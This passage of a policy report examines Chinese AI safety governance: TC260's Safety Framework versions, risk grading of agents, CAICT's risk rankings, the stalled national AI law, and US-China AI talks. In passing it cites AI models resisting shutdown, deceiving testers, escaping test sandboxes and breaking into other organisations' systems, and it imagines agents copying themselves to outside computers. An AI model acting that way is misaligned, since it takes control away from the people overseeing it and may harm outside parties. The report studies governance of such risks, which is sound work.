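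1. Assessors start with the three factors. The agent plans and acts alone, which makes it riskier than a chatbot that only answers questions. It works in medicine, where mistakes can injure people, and a single fault could affect all 200 hospitals.

2. They look for ways it could fail. It might have permission to change prescriptions as well as read them. It might take an instruction to cut costs as a reason to stop buying an expensive but essential drug. An attacker might alter a supplier's data so that the agent orders the wrong strength, or its memory might keep an old list of patients' allergies.

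3. They judge each harm. They might rate a leak of patient records as relatively serious, and a shortage of an essential drug across the whole chain as major.

4. They take the stricter result, so the agent's overall grade is major. Good protection of patients' privacy cannot offset the danger of a shortage.

5. They match precautions to the grade. If a pharmacist had to approve every order, a dangerous mistake would be less likely, and the grade might fall to relatively serious.

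This grading would give companies a reason to keep a person in charge. It would also spare harmless products a lot of paperwork, since an agent that books meeting rooms for the same hospitals would probably be graded low. The method is less suitable for frontier systems. A model that only a laboratory's own staff can use has few users and perhaps no fixed application, so it could look harmless on two of the three factors even if it could disable its own shutdown script. To reflect the danger, its grade would have to depend almost entirely on the remaining factor, the model's intelligence.

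### Innovation first, with room for mistakes

The statement of principles in version 3.0 calls promoting AI innovation the first priority. The same sentence makes preventing and resolving risks both the starting point and the goal, so people on either side of the debate over whether China puts safety first can quote it. Version 1.0 uses nearly the same wording, so the priority given to innovation in 2026 was not a retreat from the earlier position. It also remained in place through two years of stronger warnings.

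TC260 favours regulatory sandboxes, which let a company try out a new product under official supervision. (Engineers also use "sandbox" for the isolated environments from which models have escaped.) Version 3.0 has a section on making regulatory sandboxes flexible and controllable. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies says they give innovators room to make and correct mistakes, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

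This kind of tolerance makes sense for faults that people can repair. If a customer service agent gives bad refunds in a trial, the company can compensate the customers and change the software. But if an agent copied itself to outside computers, there might be nobody able to correct the mistake. TC260 partly recognises this, because the principle that encourages sandboxes also demands timely action on risks to human survival, but it does not specify when tolerance ends.

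Export controls are the clearest example of how much the word *anquan* covers. Version 3.0 says certain countries use technological monopolies and export controls to block the global supply chain, which puts China at risk of losing access to chips, software, tools and services. TC260 doesn't name the United States, but the description fits that country. Version 1.0 made the same complaint but didn't list services. The framework puts this supply risk among the inherent risks of AI, along with models resisting shutdown.

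Remedies for one of these dangers can make another worse. In version 1.0, TC260 proposed to secure the supply chain partly by releasing AI technologies as open source and developing chips and software jointly. In version 2.0, it warned that open-source models would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models. But they find the remedy unsatisfying because it amounts to better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others.

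Version 3.0 acknowledges that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and that the developer cannot repair every copy. It also says that outsiders can hardly audit closed models and that users cannot adjust their safety rules. TC260 does not conclude that developers should keep the most dangerous models closed.

### How high a priority is loss of control?

Sheehan and Singer concluded in October 2025 that TC260 had written version 2.0 mainly for a domestic audience, which made the text more likely to reflect real official thinking. TC260 released it during China's Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, shortly before a United Nations meeting at which China promoted a different AI initiative. The first version had also led to Chinese standards. There was some evidence that version 2.0 was aimed at foreigners, including an official English translation and calls for international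 cooperation. Version 3.0 also came out during Cybersecurity Week, which is consistent with Sheehan and Singer's conclusion.

They were less sure how Party leaders ranked the nearly thirty risks in version 2.0. They expected control of political content to keep driving China's binding rules, as it had until then. They interpreted the new attention to weapons, open models and loss of control as an attempt to anticipate large-scale dangers. In their view, China still gave development more weight than risk, in both practice and rhetoric, and hoped that technical standards and tests would make burdensome new regulations unnecessary.

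Version 1.0 had already warned that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and had told developers to exclude sensitive data on these subjects from training. Version 2.0 was therefore less new on weapons than their account may suggest, though it added detail, such as the possibility that terrorists could use AI systems that retrieve information from outside sources.

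In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, released a 58-page report on AI safety that explicitly ranks priorities. According to AI Safety in China, the report ranks them by the severity and likelihood of each harm and the maturity of the technology behind it.

| Priority | Kind of risk | CAICT's reasons |
|---|---|---|
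| High | Risks that current systems already produce | Serious and likely |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Likely, with mature technology, but less severe |
| Medium to low | Loss of control and self-awareness in very advanced AI | Very severe, but unlikely soon, with immature technology |
| Low | Possible examples include uses still at the proof-of-concept stage | Limited threat so far |

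CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control. But its method has a weakness with rare disasters. It counts both technological maturity and likelihood, so a danger is ranked lower twice for not having arrived yet, even though preparation is most useful before it arrives. Ranking risks by expected harm alone could produce a different order, because a very small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh a likely but minor one.

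The ranking came ten months before version 3.0. TC260's examples of models that resist shutdown and deceive testers weaken the case for treating loss of control as a remote problem, though in none of them did people permanently fail to stop an AI. CAICT may have begun to change its view. In February 2026 it added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its AI Safety Benchmark, a set of tests for models. AI Safety in China noted that the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list.

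CAICT had done more work on misuse in cyberattacks. The 2025 report included tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, and rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. In one group of tests, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. The think tank had measurements for this kind of misuse but mostly scenarios for loss of control, which probably affected the order of its priorities.

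Chinese officials may be more confident than Western researchers that people can manage AI. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. This view is consistent with both the alarming examples in version 3.0 and its preference for innovation.

### From framework to standard to rule

The Framework carries no penalties, but it may still influence companies. In the broadcast interview, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen calls version 3.0 a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. The Framework's ideas can also reach companies through the standards the CAC uses in filing. Sheehan and Singer compare the Framework to the voluntary guidance on AI risk from the US standards institute, NIST, but expect China to turn its version into technical standards and regulatory tools much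 faster.

Labels on AI-made content went from a proposal to binding rules in less than a year. In September 2024, version 1.0 of the Framework called for standards and regulations on visible and hidden labels. In January 2025, TC260 published a plan of the standards needed to carry out the Framework. The labelling measures followed in March, and they took effect on September 1 along with the mandatory standard GB 45438-2025.

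This is weaker evidence of the Framework's influence than the dates suggest, because the deep synthesis rules had required labels since January 2023. TC260 was developing a duty the CAC already wanted. Labels also address the CAC's long-standing concern with online content and do not help keep an AI under human control.

In the same 2024 document, TC260 made the more ambitious suggestion that China register AI systems whose computing and reasoning abilities reach a certain threshold. This would have resembled the American and European thresholds based on computing power, and it could have covered a powerful model before the public used it. The proposal has not become a rule, and the filing duty still has no such threshold.

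Risk grading is about halfway to becoming a requirement. Ten days after releasing version 2.0 of the Framework, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard on risk grading, and the draft with five levels followed. In April 2026 the committee listed the grading of AI applications among its priorities for the year. Even a finished standard would be mandatory only if a regulator required it, and the Framework leaves each sector's authorities to adapt the scheme to their own field.

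Developers of frontier systems are still not legally required to use the circuit breakers and one-click controls described in version 2.0. Such a rule would need tests of whether the controls work, and China lacks some much simpler tests. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC centre that helped write version 3.0, told state television that China still needed regular professional testing for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. According to Li, China has already built a three-layer assessment system, in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks.

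Agents may be the next case. Zhao Jingwu (2026) reports in *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务*, a Legal Daily article, that the Party's cyberspace commission recently issued a national plan for digital development. The plan calls for better assessment and filing of agents, models that run on devices, and human-like services. Zhao warns that an agent out of control can search for weaknesses and write phishing messages without pause, while the defenders still depend on human labour. The plan does not oblige developers to file anything. If the CAC turns it into a rule, officials could use the filing forms to ask about an agent's permissions, planning, tools and memory, and could refuse a filing number to a company whose answers were inadequate.

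## What happened to China's planned AI law?

In June 2023 the State Council announced that it was preparing a national AI law. As of early December 2026, it has not published a draft. This matters because a statute could do things the CAC's rules cannot, such as letting officials halt the training of a dangerous model or covering models that a laboratory never offers to the public. Anyone who argues that China has been steadier than Western governments has to explain why it still has no such law.

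### Four years of legislative plans

The State Council and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC) each publish an annual legislative plan. The State Council's plan lists the bills that ministries are drafting, and the Standing Committee's lists the bills it expects to debate. Both plans have a lower tier of preparatory projects. NPC Observer (2024), a website that follows the legislature, describes the Standing Committee's preparatory projects as bills that will probably pass eventually but are unlikely to come up that year.

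| Year | State Council's wording on AI | Standing Committee's wording on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | "preparing a draft Artificial Intelligence Law for submission" | No AI law in the annual plan; "healthy development of artificial intelligence" in the five-year plan |
| 2024 | Draft AI law again among the bills "prepared to be submitted" | Projects on "cyber governance, and the healthy development of artificial intelligence" |
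| 2025 | "Advance legislative work on the healthy development of AI" | Projects on "governing illegal conduct online and the healthy development of AI" |
| 2026 | "accelerate comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence" | Projects on "governing online violence and the healthy development of AI" |

The 2023 wording comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Announced State Council Legislative Work Plan 2023* (2023) and the 2024 wording from National Law Review. The AI law was only a preparatory project in both years, but some accounts made it sound imminent. In *China to draw up AI regulation in 2023*, Feng (2023) described Beijing as racing the EU and the United States to regulate. The law firm Akin Gump wrote in *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) that the State Council would submit the draft that year.

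The Standing Committee never listed an AI law by name. NPC Observer's *China's National Legislature Releases 2023 Legislative Plan* (2023) mentions none in that year's plan, which came out eight days before the State Council's. In September 2023 the committee issued a plan for its whole term, which runs to 2028, listing 130 projects but no AI law. In NPC Observer's translation (2023), AI appears only in a clause that lets the committee take up unlisted bills to carry out the Party leadership's decisions.

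The committee's plans for 2024, 2025 and 2026 all use the phrase "healthy development of AI". Under each plan, the bodies concerned are to proceed with research and drafting, and any debate is to wait until circumstances allow. Only the topic listed beside AI changed from year to year.

The State Council's plan did change. *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025) lists 16 bills to submit, 25 in preparation and 30 regulations to write or revise, none of them about AI. The plan mentions AI in only one sentence, at the end of a paragraph on science, education and culture. It assigns a drafting body to each of the 16 bills and 30 regulations but to no AI project. The published version is marked as abridged, so the full plan might contain more, but the State Council had listed the AI law openly in the two previous years.

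Observers described the change differently. Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) reported that the law "did not advance on the priority ladder". Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China* describes a shift from a standalone law to promoting AI's healthy development within the existing legal system. The plans support Chambers more than Trivium, because the AI law had dropped in priority. The State Council withdrew a named bill but kept the subject, using the vaguer phrase that the legislature had used since 2023.

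The change was therefore more than a renaming, but it doesn't mean the law was dropped. "Legislative work" could mean a new statute, a regulation, or an amendment to an existing law, such as the AI clause that the legislature added to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025.

### The scholars' model law

While officials worked in private, legal scholars published drafts of their own. A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state institution, wrote the first in August 2023. It appeared in English as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Several law institutes and universities published version 2.0 on April 16, 2024. Neither version has legal force.

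Both versions used a "negative list" of AI activities that would need a licence. According to Akin Gump, version 2.0 would require only registration for activities outside the list, to avoid overburdening the industry. China regulates foreign investment in a similar way, with a negative list of restricted and prohibited sectors.

The law's effect on developers of frontier systems would have depended almost entirely on what the list covered. If the government had listed the training of highly capable models, a laboratory would have needed permission even for a model it kept for its own staff. That would have gone further than the Interim Measures, which exempt models used only internally, and California's SB 53, which does not require a licence. If the list had covered only sensitive uses, such as medicine or policing, the same laboratory could have registered and continued its work.

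Support for a law continued after the State Council removed the bill from its plan. In June 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, NPC deputies proposed an AI law that would grade risks, assess ethical effects, set out legal duties across the AI life cycle and support innovation.

### Growth first

A senior legislative official warned against regulating AI too heavily before the State Council removed the bill. Wang Hongyu, who directs research at the NPC's Legislative Affairs Commission, spoke at a Beijing conference on internet law in July 2024. Geopolitechs (2024) reports that Wang accepted that AI carried risks but warned against exaggerating them. He argued that pursuing safety excessively could slow the technology and make China lose its competitive advantage.

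Wang summed up the principle as 不发展就是最大的不安全, or "not developing is the greatest insecurity". The last three characters negate *anquan*. On this view, a law that slowed AI down could make China less secure. Wang also cited Britain's "Red Flag Act" of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of early motor vehicles, as an example of a law holding back an industry.

Wang preferred to start with smaller steps. Courts and lawmakers could interpret existing statutes to settle questions such as the use of copyrighted work in training. The State Council or local governments could regulate particular uses, and short laws or amendments could deal with urgent problems. Geopolitechs concluded that China would not enact an AI law for at least two or three years. That forecast has held up well so far.

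The economy gave officials another reason to be cautious about imposing heavy new duties on AI, an industry that promised growth. *关于2025年国民经济和社会发展计划执行情况与2026年国民经济和社会发展计划草案的报告* (2026), which the NDRC, China's planning agency, presented to the legislature in March 2026, described external shocks of a kind rarely seen in recent years, combined with difficult trade-offs at home. Jeremy Wallace, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins University, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) that the collapse of a property bubble, which government policy had brought about, demoralised the urban middle and upper classes.

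Officials also had a recent example of heavy regulation. Between 2020 and 2022, the authorities blocked the share sale of the payments company Ant Group, fined Alibaba and the ride-hailing company Didi, and tightened rules across the technology sector. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, writes in the same forum that such sharp swings can frighten investors and entrepreneurs. The campaign had ended before the State Council first listed an AI law in 2023.

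China Policy's *government work report reaffirms AI+ initiative* (2025) lists DeepSeek's global recognition in January 2025 among the successes that led the government to renew its support for AI that March. The same month, the NPC Standing Committee promised more research on AI legislation. MLex's *China's top legislature charts deliberate path on AI, new tech legislation* (2025) describes this as a cautious approach, taken while the industry was calling for growth and China was competing with the United States. Two months later, the State Council's plan no longer included the AI law.

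The turn towards development began before DeepSeek's success. Wang had spoken six months earlier, and the government had announced its "AI Plus" initiative before that, in March 2024, as Global Times' *China to launch AI Plus initiative* (2024) reported.

In August 2025 the State Council set out AI Plus in detail. The plan is to use AI in six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. In the Chinese text, the adoption target for agents and similar applications rises from over 70% in 2027 to over 90% in 2030. The "intelligent economy" is meant to be an important source of growth by 2030, and China is meant to enter a new stage of intelligent economy and society by 2035. The plan also supports open-source AI and, according to Chambers, encourages universities to give students credit for contributing to open-source projects.

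The targets give local officials and ministries measurable goals for AI adoption. Chambers notes that the State Council also stressed the need for a legal system that ensures AI safety, but that goal has no comparable number or deadline.

### Triggers and sandboxes

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the government released in March 2026, sets policy through 2030. In the DigiChina forum, the economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in it, compared with six in the previous plan. The plan also proposes exploring "trigger-based" and "sandbox" regulation.

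Under trigger-based regulation, officials let a technology develop and step in quickly once specific risks appear. Zhang, who gives generative AI as an example, writes that the state tolerates uncertainty at first and often delays sweeping rules until problems are visible, systematic and politically important. Her account fits the missing AI law well, but it is less convincing for chatbot regulation, because the CAC published its draft rule less than five months after ChatGPT's release, when most of the dangers were still predictions.

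In sandbox regulation, the government has to act first because existing law would otherwise keep a product off the market. Zhang's example is the driverless car, since traffic laws assume a vehicle has a driver. Chinese officials set aside limited zones for testing, authorised pilot services, and then gradually added rules on liability, insurance and technical standards. Robotaxis now run in more than 20 Chinese cities, compared with six American cities where commercial service is allowed.

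A sandbox suits driverless cars because officials can limit the area and count the accidents. Trigger-based regulation is riskier for frontier systems because the first clear sign of danger could be a disaster that nobody can undo. It works only if dangerous models give early warnings that do little damage, such as the escapes from test environments that TC260 described in its 2026 Safety Framework. Officials also need to hear about those warnings, and no Chinese rule yet requires a laboratory to report an incident involving a model it uses only internally.

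### Legislation returns in 2026

Officials began to promise faster work on legislation in March 2026. Justice Minister He Rong said that China would accelerate its research on AI legislation and ensure both development and security, according to World Internet Conference (2026), an organisation based in China. But the Standing Committee again said only, in its annual report, that it would strengthen research on AI legislation. Xu Anbiao, a member of the committee, told Global Times (2026) that AI law was a worldwide problem and needed a balance between regulating and supporting the technology.

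On May 11 the government released both legislative plans for the year, as Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) reported. According to a partial translation by Sun (2026) in the AI law newsletter *Ctrl+AI+Reg*, the State Council promises in its plan to speed up "comprehensive legislation" on AI, together with laws on data, computing power, algorithms, cybersecurity and supply chains, and rules for important uses of AI.

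The word "comprehensive" was a real change from 2025, since it suggests a general law rather than another amendment. But the State Council did not restore the AI law to the position it held in 2023 and 2024. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) lists a draft amendment to the Road Traffic Safety Law that the State Council will submit and a draft cybercrime law that it is preparing. For AI, the summary mentions only an intention to legislate and names no draft. None of the 34 bills in the Standing Committee's plan for debate in 2026 is an AI law.

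On May 27 Vice-Minister of Justice Wu Zeng repeated the promise in slightly weaker terms. According to Huanqiu, the Global Times' Chinese-language site, Wu said the government would speed up *research* on comprehensive AI legislation. Wu mentioned this legislation and a law for the "low-altitude economy" (businesses such as drone delivery) under the heading of promoting science and technology.

The NDRC made a more detailed announcement on November 3. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of its department for innovation and high technology, said that China was speeding up AI legislation and would set safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI. The Phoenix AI Research Institute (2026), part of a Chinese news site, reports these other commitments:

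- Companies will get transition periods and guidance to reduce the cost of complying.
- Individual industries will get their own regulatory sandboxes.
- Developers and operators should manage risks better and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative.
- Officials will regularly review the rules and revise outdated provisions.

Much of this was already in the May plan, including regulation of important uses and support for data, computing power and algorithms. The life-cycle standards may be the most important addition for frontier AI because a model's life cycle begins with its data and training, so they could apply before a company offers the model to anyone. The disclosure duty could also fill a gap, since in April the CAC had removed a requirement to report serious dangers from its rules on AI companions.

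The rules have not been published, so Phoenix's description of the system as one of the most comprehensive AI safety frameworks in the world is premature. As of early December 2026, there is no official draft of the AI law and no date for submitting one to the legislature. The NDRC has not specified how long the transition periods will last, which industries will have sandboxes, or whether the life-cycle standards will be mandatory. The Standing Committee can add a bill during the year, so an AI law could move faster than the committee's plans suggest, but it has not yet added one.

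### A policy cycle or a constant course?

One explanation for this history is a policy cycle in which officials tighten control when they think China's technology is strong and loosen it when they think the country is falling behind. The alternative is that policy has kept the same direction and only its pace has varied. On this view, officials have written narrow rules and promoted the industry throughout, while leaving the general law until they know what it should contain.

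| Date | Event | Policy cycle | Constant course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2022 | Crackdown on technology firms | Fits; the firms were rich and powerful | Fits poorly |
| June 2023 | AI law enters the State Council's plan | Fits poorly; ChatGPT had just shown an American lead | Fits |
| July 2023 | CAC softens its chatbot rule | Fits | Fits |
| March 2025 | Labelling measures | Fits; DeepSeek had just succeeded | Fits |
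| May 2025 | AI law leaves the State Council's plan | Fits poorly, for the same reason | Fits poorly |
| August 2025 | AI Plus plan | Fits poorly | Fits |
| April 2026 | Rules on AI companions | Fits | Fits |
| May–November 2026 | Officials promise faster legislation | Fits | Fits |

The cycle theory fits 2025 least well. If strength leads to tighter control, DeepSeek's success should have helped the AI law, but the State Council removed it four months later. A supporter could reply that officials need time to gain confidence, and they had more reason to be confident by November 2026. Phoenix cites a study in which Chinese open models had 17.1% of worldwide downloads over the past year, compared with 15.8% for American models. But if the delay can be as long as two years, the theory can explain almost any date.

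The dangers of AI could also explain the renewed interest in legislation, even if confidence had not changed. Phoenix links the NDRC's timing to a series of incidents in 2026. These included the OpenAI case at Hugging Face and three cases, found by Anthropic in more than 141,000 test runs, in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. If that link is right, this would be trigger-based regulation, with American accidents as the trigger. However, the State Council promised comprehensive legislation in May, two months before the Hugging Face break-in.

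The view that China held a constant course fits more of the dates since 2023. The CAC issued binding rules both before and after the AI law disappeared from the plan, and the legislature kept the same phrase about healthy development. Officials also promoted AI throughout, so the AI Plus plan was not a sudden change in policy. But a change of pace alone would not have required the State Council to stop naming the bill in May 2025, after naming it for two years.

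Unlike Trump's revocation of Biden's reporting requirement, the reversal removed no duty, because the bill had never imposed one. But the State Council went from preparing a draft of the law that could most easily have covered frontier systems to promising research.

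## What have Chinese leaders said about AI danger, and did rules follow?

Chinese leaders have said since October 2023 that AI must stay under human control. Regulators have repeated this in safety frameworks, but as of early December 2026 they have not made it a binding rule for frontier systems. Abroad, China has used the same language to found an international organisation and to open talks with the United States. Those talks have produced a channel for AI incidents and some loosely worded understandings.

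### Eight statements, 2023–2026

The last column of the table shows what came next on the same subject, which does not prove that the statement caused it.

| Date | Speaker and rank | Audience | Words | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Xi Jinping, Party leader and president, launching the Global AI Governance Initiative | Foreign leaders in Beijing | AI "always remains under human control" | Safety Framework 1.0, after 11 months |
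| November 2023 | Wu Zhaohui, vice-minister of science, representing China at Bletchley | 28 governments and the EU | Risk of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (joint declaration) | Clause on long-term risks in a TC260 document, after four months; gone from the main text of the 2025 standard |
| July 2024 | The Party's Central Committee, at its Third Plenum | Party and state officials | "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" | Safety Framework 1.0, after two months; AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law, after 15 |
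| January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang, vice-premier and member of the Politburo Standing Committee | Business and political leaders at Davos | Good brakes let a driver "step on the accelerator with confidence" | CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, after one month; no rule |
| April 2025 | Xi, at a Politburo study session | The Party's 24 most senior officials | "safe, reliable and controllable" | AI law left the State Council's plan the next month; Safety Framework 2.0, after five |
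| July 2025 | Li Qiang, premier and second-ranked leader | World AI Conference, Shanghai | AI's risks "are drawing widespread attention" | AI Plus plan, after one month; Safety Framework 2.0, after two |
| July 2026 | Xi | World AI Conference | AI should "always remain under human control" | Safety Framework 3.0, after two months; NDRC promise of rules, in under four |
| September 2026 | Chen Yixin, minister of state security | Readers of a government outlet | AI is "directly threatening our political security" | No published rule by early December |

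Xi's best-known line on AI was almost three years old when he used it in Shanghai. The 2023 initiative had already called for developers to keep AI under human control and for systems to be tested according to their level of risk. Two weeks after Xi launched it, China joined the United States, Britain and the EU in the Bletchley Declaration, which included loss of control among its concerns. MIRI cites both texts in its memo on Chinese attitudes to AI governance.

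The Third Plenum carried more weight inside China because the Central Committee set the Party's reform programme up to 2029 there. The sentence on AI safety appears beside passages on disaster response, food and drug safety and biosecurity, so the drafters seem to have been concerned about physical harm as well as unwelcome speech. A separate sentence on generative AI appears in the section on managing online content. A study guide then told Party cadres to give up unrestrained growth that sacrifices safety. But that same month, the legislative official Wang Hongyu said in Beijing that not developing was "the greatest insecurity".

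Ding is the leader whom the Asia Society associates with technology and growth, and in his remark about brakes he presented safety as something that would let China move faster. China introduced CnAISDA at a summit in Paris the following month. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference reports that an NDRC official, Huo Fupeng, later confirmed publicly that institutions had set it up "with the support of the government". The labelling measures of March 2025 were planned before Davos, so Ding's speech cannot explain them.

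At a Politburo study session in April 2025, after an expert's lecture, Xi asked officials to speed up work on AI laws and to build systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The next month, the State Council removed the AI law from its legislative plan. Defenders of the government could argue that narrower documents can supply the policies, norms and ethical principles Xi also asked for. In September, TC260 published a voluntary guide on reporting AI incidents, which addresses his request for emergency response.

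Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured the Politburo in April. In July he warned the World AI Conference that an AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control", Concordia AI reports. The Party does not publish these lectures, so it is unclear whether he gave the Politburo the same warning. His July remarks do show that the leaders heard from an expert who took loss of control seriously.

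Judging by the official summary, Li Qiang's speech at that conference added little to his speech there a year earlier. Concordia AI, whose staff heard it in person, notes that he covered some subjects in more depth than the summary does and that the government did not publish the full text. At another session, Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned more specifically that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

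The conference also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals, including sharing information about threats, recognising other countries' safety tests and tracing misuse. Concordia AI found it unclear how the plan would be implemented, since the conference issued it instead of the central government and it named no government body responsible. A month later the State Council, which Li heads, issued its AI Plus plan with numerical targets for adoption, but the safety proposals had no such targets.

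### Xi in Shanghai and Chen on American models

No premier or higher-ranking leader attended the World AI Conference before 2024. Premier Li went in 2024 and 2025, and Xi gave the main speech on July 17, 2026. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), he called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. He had given the Politburo nearly the same list 15 months earlier. The repetition suggests that his concern had lasted, but also that China still lacked the systems he had asked for.

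In the same passage, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". Chinese officials often use such language about American export controls, so a foreign government that agreed with Xi about human control would also find a complaint about chip restrictions in his appeal.

Diplomats repeated the message over the summer. In August, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs compared development and security to "the two wings of a bird". The same month, Sun Xiaobo, the ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, The Straits Times reports. In September, Sun Lei, China's deputy representative to the UN, urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race.

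Chen Yixin described a different danger in his article of September 13, saying that American models such as Mythos could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure. If the main threat is an attacker using an American model, China needs stronger network defences and its own technology, and a rule restraining Chinese laboratories would do little to help. TC260 published version 3.0 of its Framework on September 14, too soon for Chen's article to have influenced it.

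### When a statement predicts a rule

Some earlier statements led to binding rules. The Party outline of December 2020, which preceded the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, named the products for officials to regulate. Most statements since 2023 concern AI as a whole, and another general document usually followed.

The Third Plenum is a partial exception because it called for a specific measure, a safety oversight system. More than two years later, China has the AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law and several product rules, but no oversight system specifically for frontier AI.

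It may be too soon to conclude that the later statements failed to lead to rules. The CAC issued its first major AI rule three years and two months after Xi's October 2018 speech on safe and controllable AI. At that pace, a rule prompted by the Third Plenum would not come until September 2027. However, about the same amount of time has already passed since the 2023 initiative without a resulting rule.

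Safety Frameworks have followed the speeches much more quickly, but the timing is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. TC260 publishes a new version every September, so one would follow any speech within a year. The content is better evidence, since each version gave loss of control more prominence than the last. Even so, the influence may run the other way, with Xi endorsing work that was already under way. TC260 made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle in September 2025, ten months before Xi spoke in Shanghai of measures to forestall it. The agent guidelines, which warn of "loss of operational control", also came out two months before his speech.

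The speeches have had less effect on what companies must do. The Straits Times describes the agent guidelines as turning leaders' principles into more specific rules. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, but this is not binding. When a leader warned about human control between 2023 and 2026, experts were fairly likely to write about the subject, but companies were unlikely to face new requirements soon afterwards.

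### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has created an international AI institution through diplomacy before passing an AI law. Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation in July 2025. Official media said it aimed to promote cooperation on innovation, narrow the gap between countries with and without AI, and coordinate governance. Concordia AI found too few details at the time to judge what the organisation might become.

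A year later in Shanghai, governments signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, counts 29 countries in WAICO, none a major Western democracy. Asia Times refers to AI partnerships between China and 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, and the two figures agree if the larger one includes China. In September, Singapore was considering an invitation to join, according to a Straits Times headline.

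At the launch, Xi mainly offered help with using AI. Over five years, China will provide developing countries with 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars. It will open application centres with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and give 30 countries access to an AI weather-warning system. Ng and Chan (2026) report in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* that he called for a "symphony of global cooperation".

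These offers are useful to a country with few engineers, and they may win China support in other negotiations. But they do not limit what any member may build, and none of Xi's pledges at the launch involves testing frontier systems or inspecting laboratories. WAICO could take up such work later under its governance aim, but few members other than China train frontier systems, so its rules would bind hardly anyone else.

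Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg interprets this as a criticism of American chip controls, or of any system that would favour a few top models over open-source ones. Pakistan's foreign minister also said that keeping human judgement and control was the top priority, so Pakistan, like Xi in his speech, combined support for safety with opposition to restrictions.

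### From Lima to Shenzhen

Xi and President Biden met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first understanding between Chinese and American leaders about human control over machine decisions. Dawat Media 24's *Beijing calls for deeper US–China cooperation on AI governance* calls it an early sign of limited convergence on AI and security. The understanding does not cover AI in conventional weapons or commercial laboratories, and it includes no way to verify compliance.

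Xi and President Trump then met three times in 2026. The two governments' accounts of those meetings overlap less than the headlines suggest.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Both sides are preparing a formal channel on AI | The leaders agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI |
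| Washington, September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents; a dialogue on risks and benefits, continuing in November | A channel for AI incidents; the two sides can continue the dialogue and jointly prevent misuse |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails", not defined; humans involved in military decisions | Xi called for more communication on AI safety and for human control |

The Beijing summit produced only an agreement to talk about AI. A Foreign Ministry spokesman announced the agreement on May 19 in answer to a question, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments signed nothing on AI guardrails, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither side's official summary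 explicitly mentioned their competition over technology. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

The dialogue began in September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. The talks were the first on AI under Trump. China's commerce ministry called them the first between the two countries, but Biden's officials had discussed AI with Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

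On the morning of the Washington summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. A few hours later, however, Xi stood beside him and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI development under human control.

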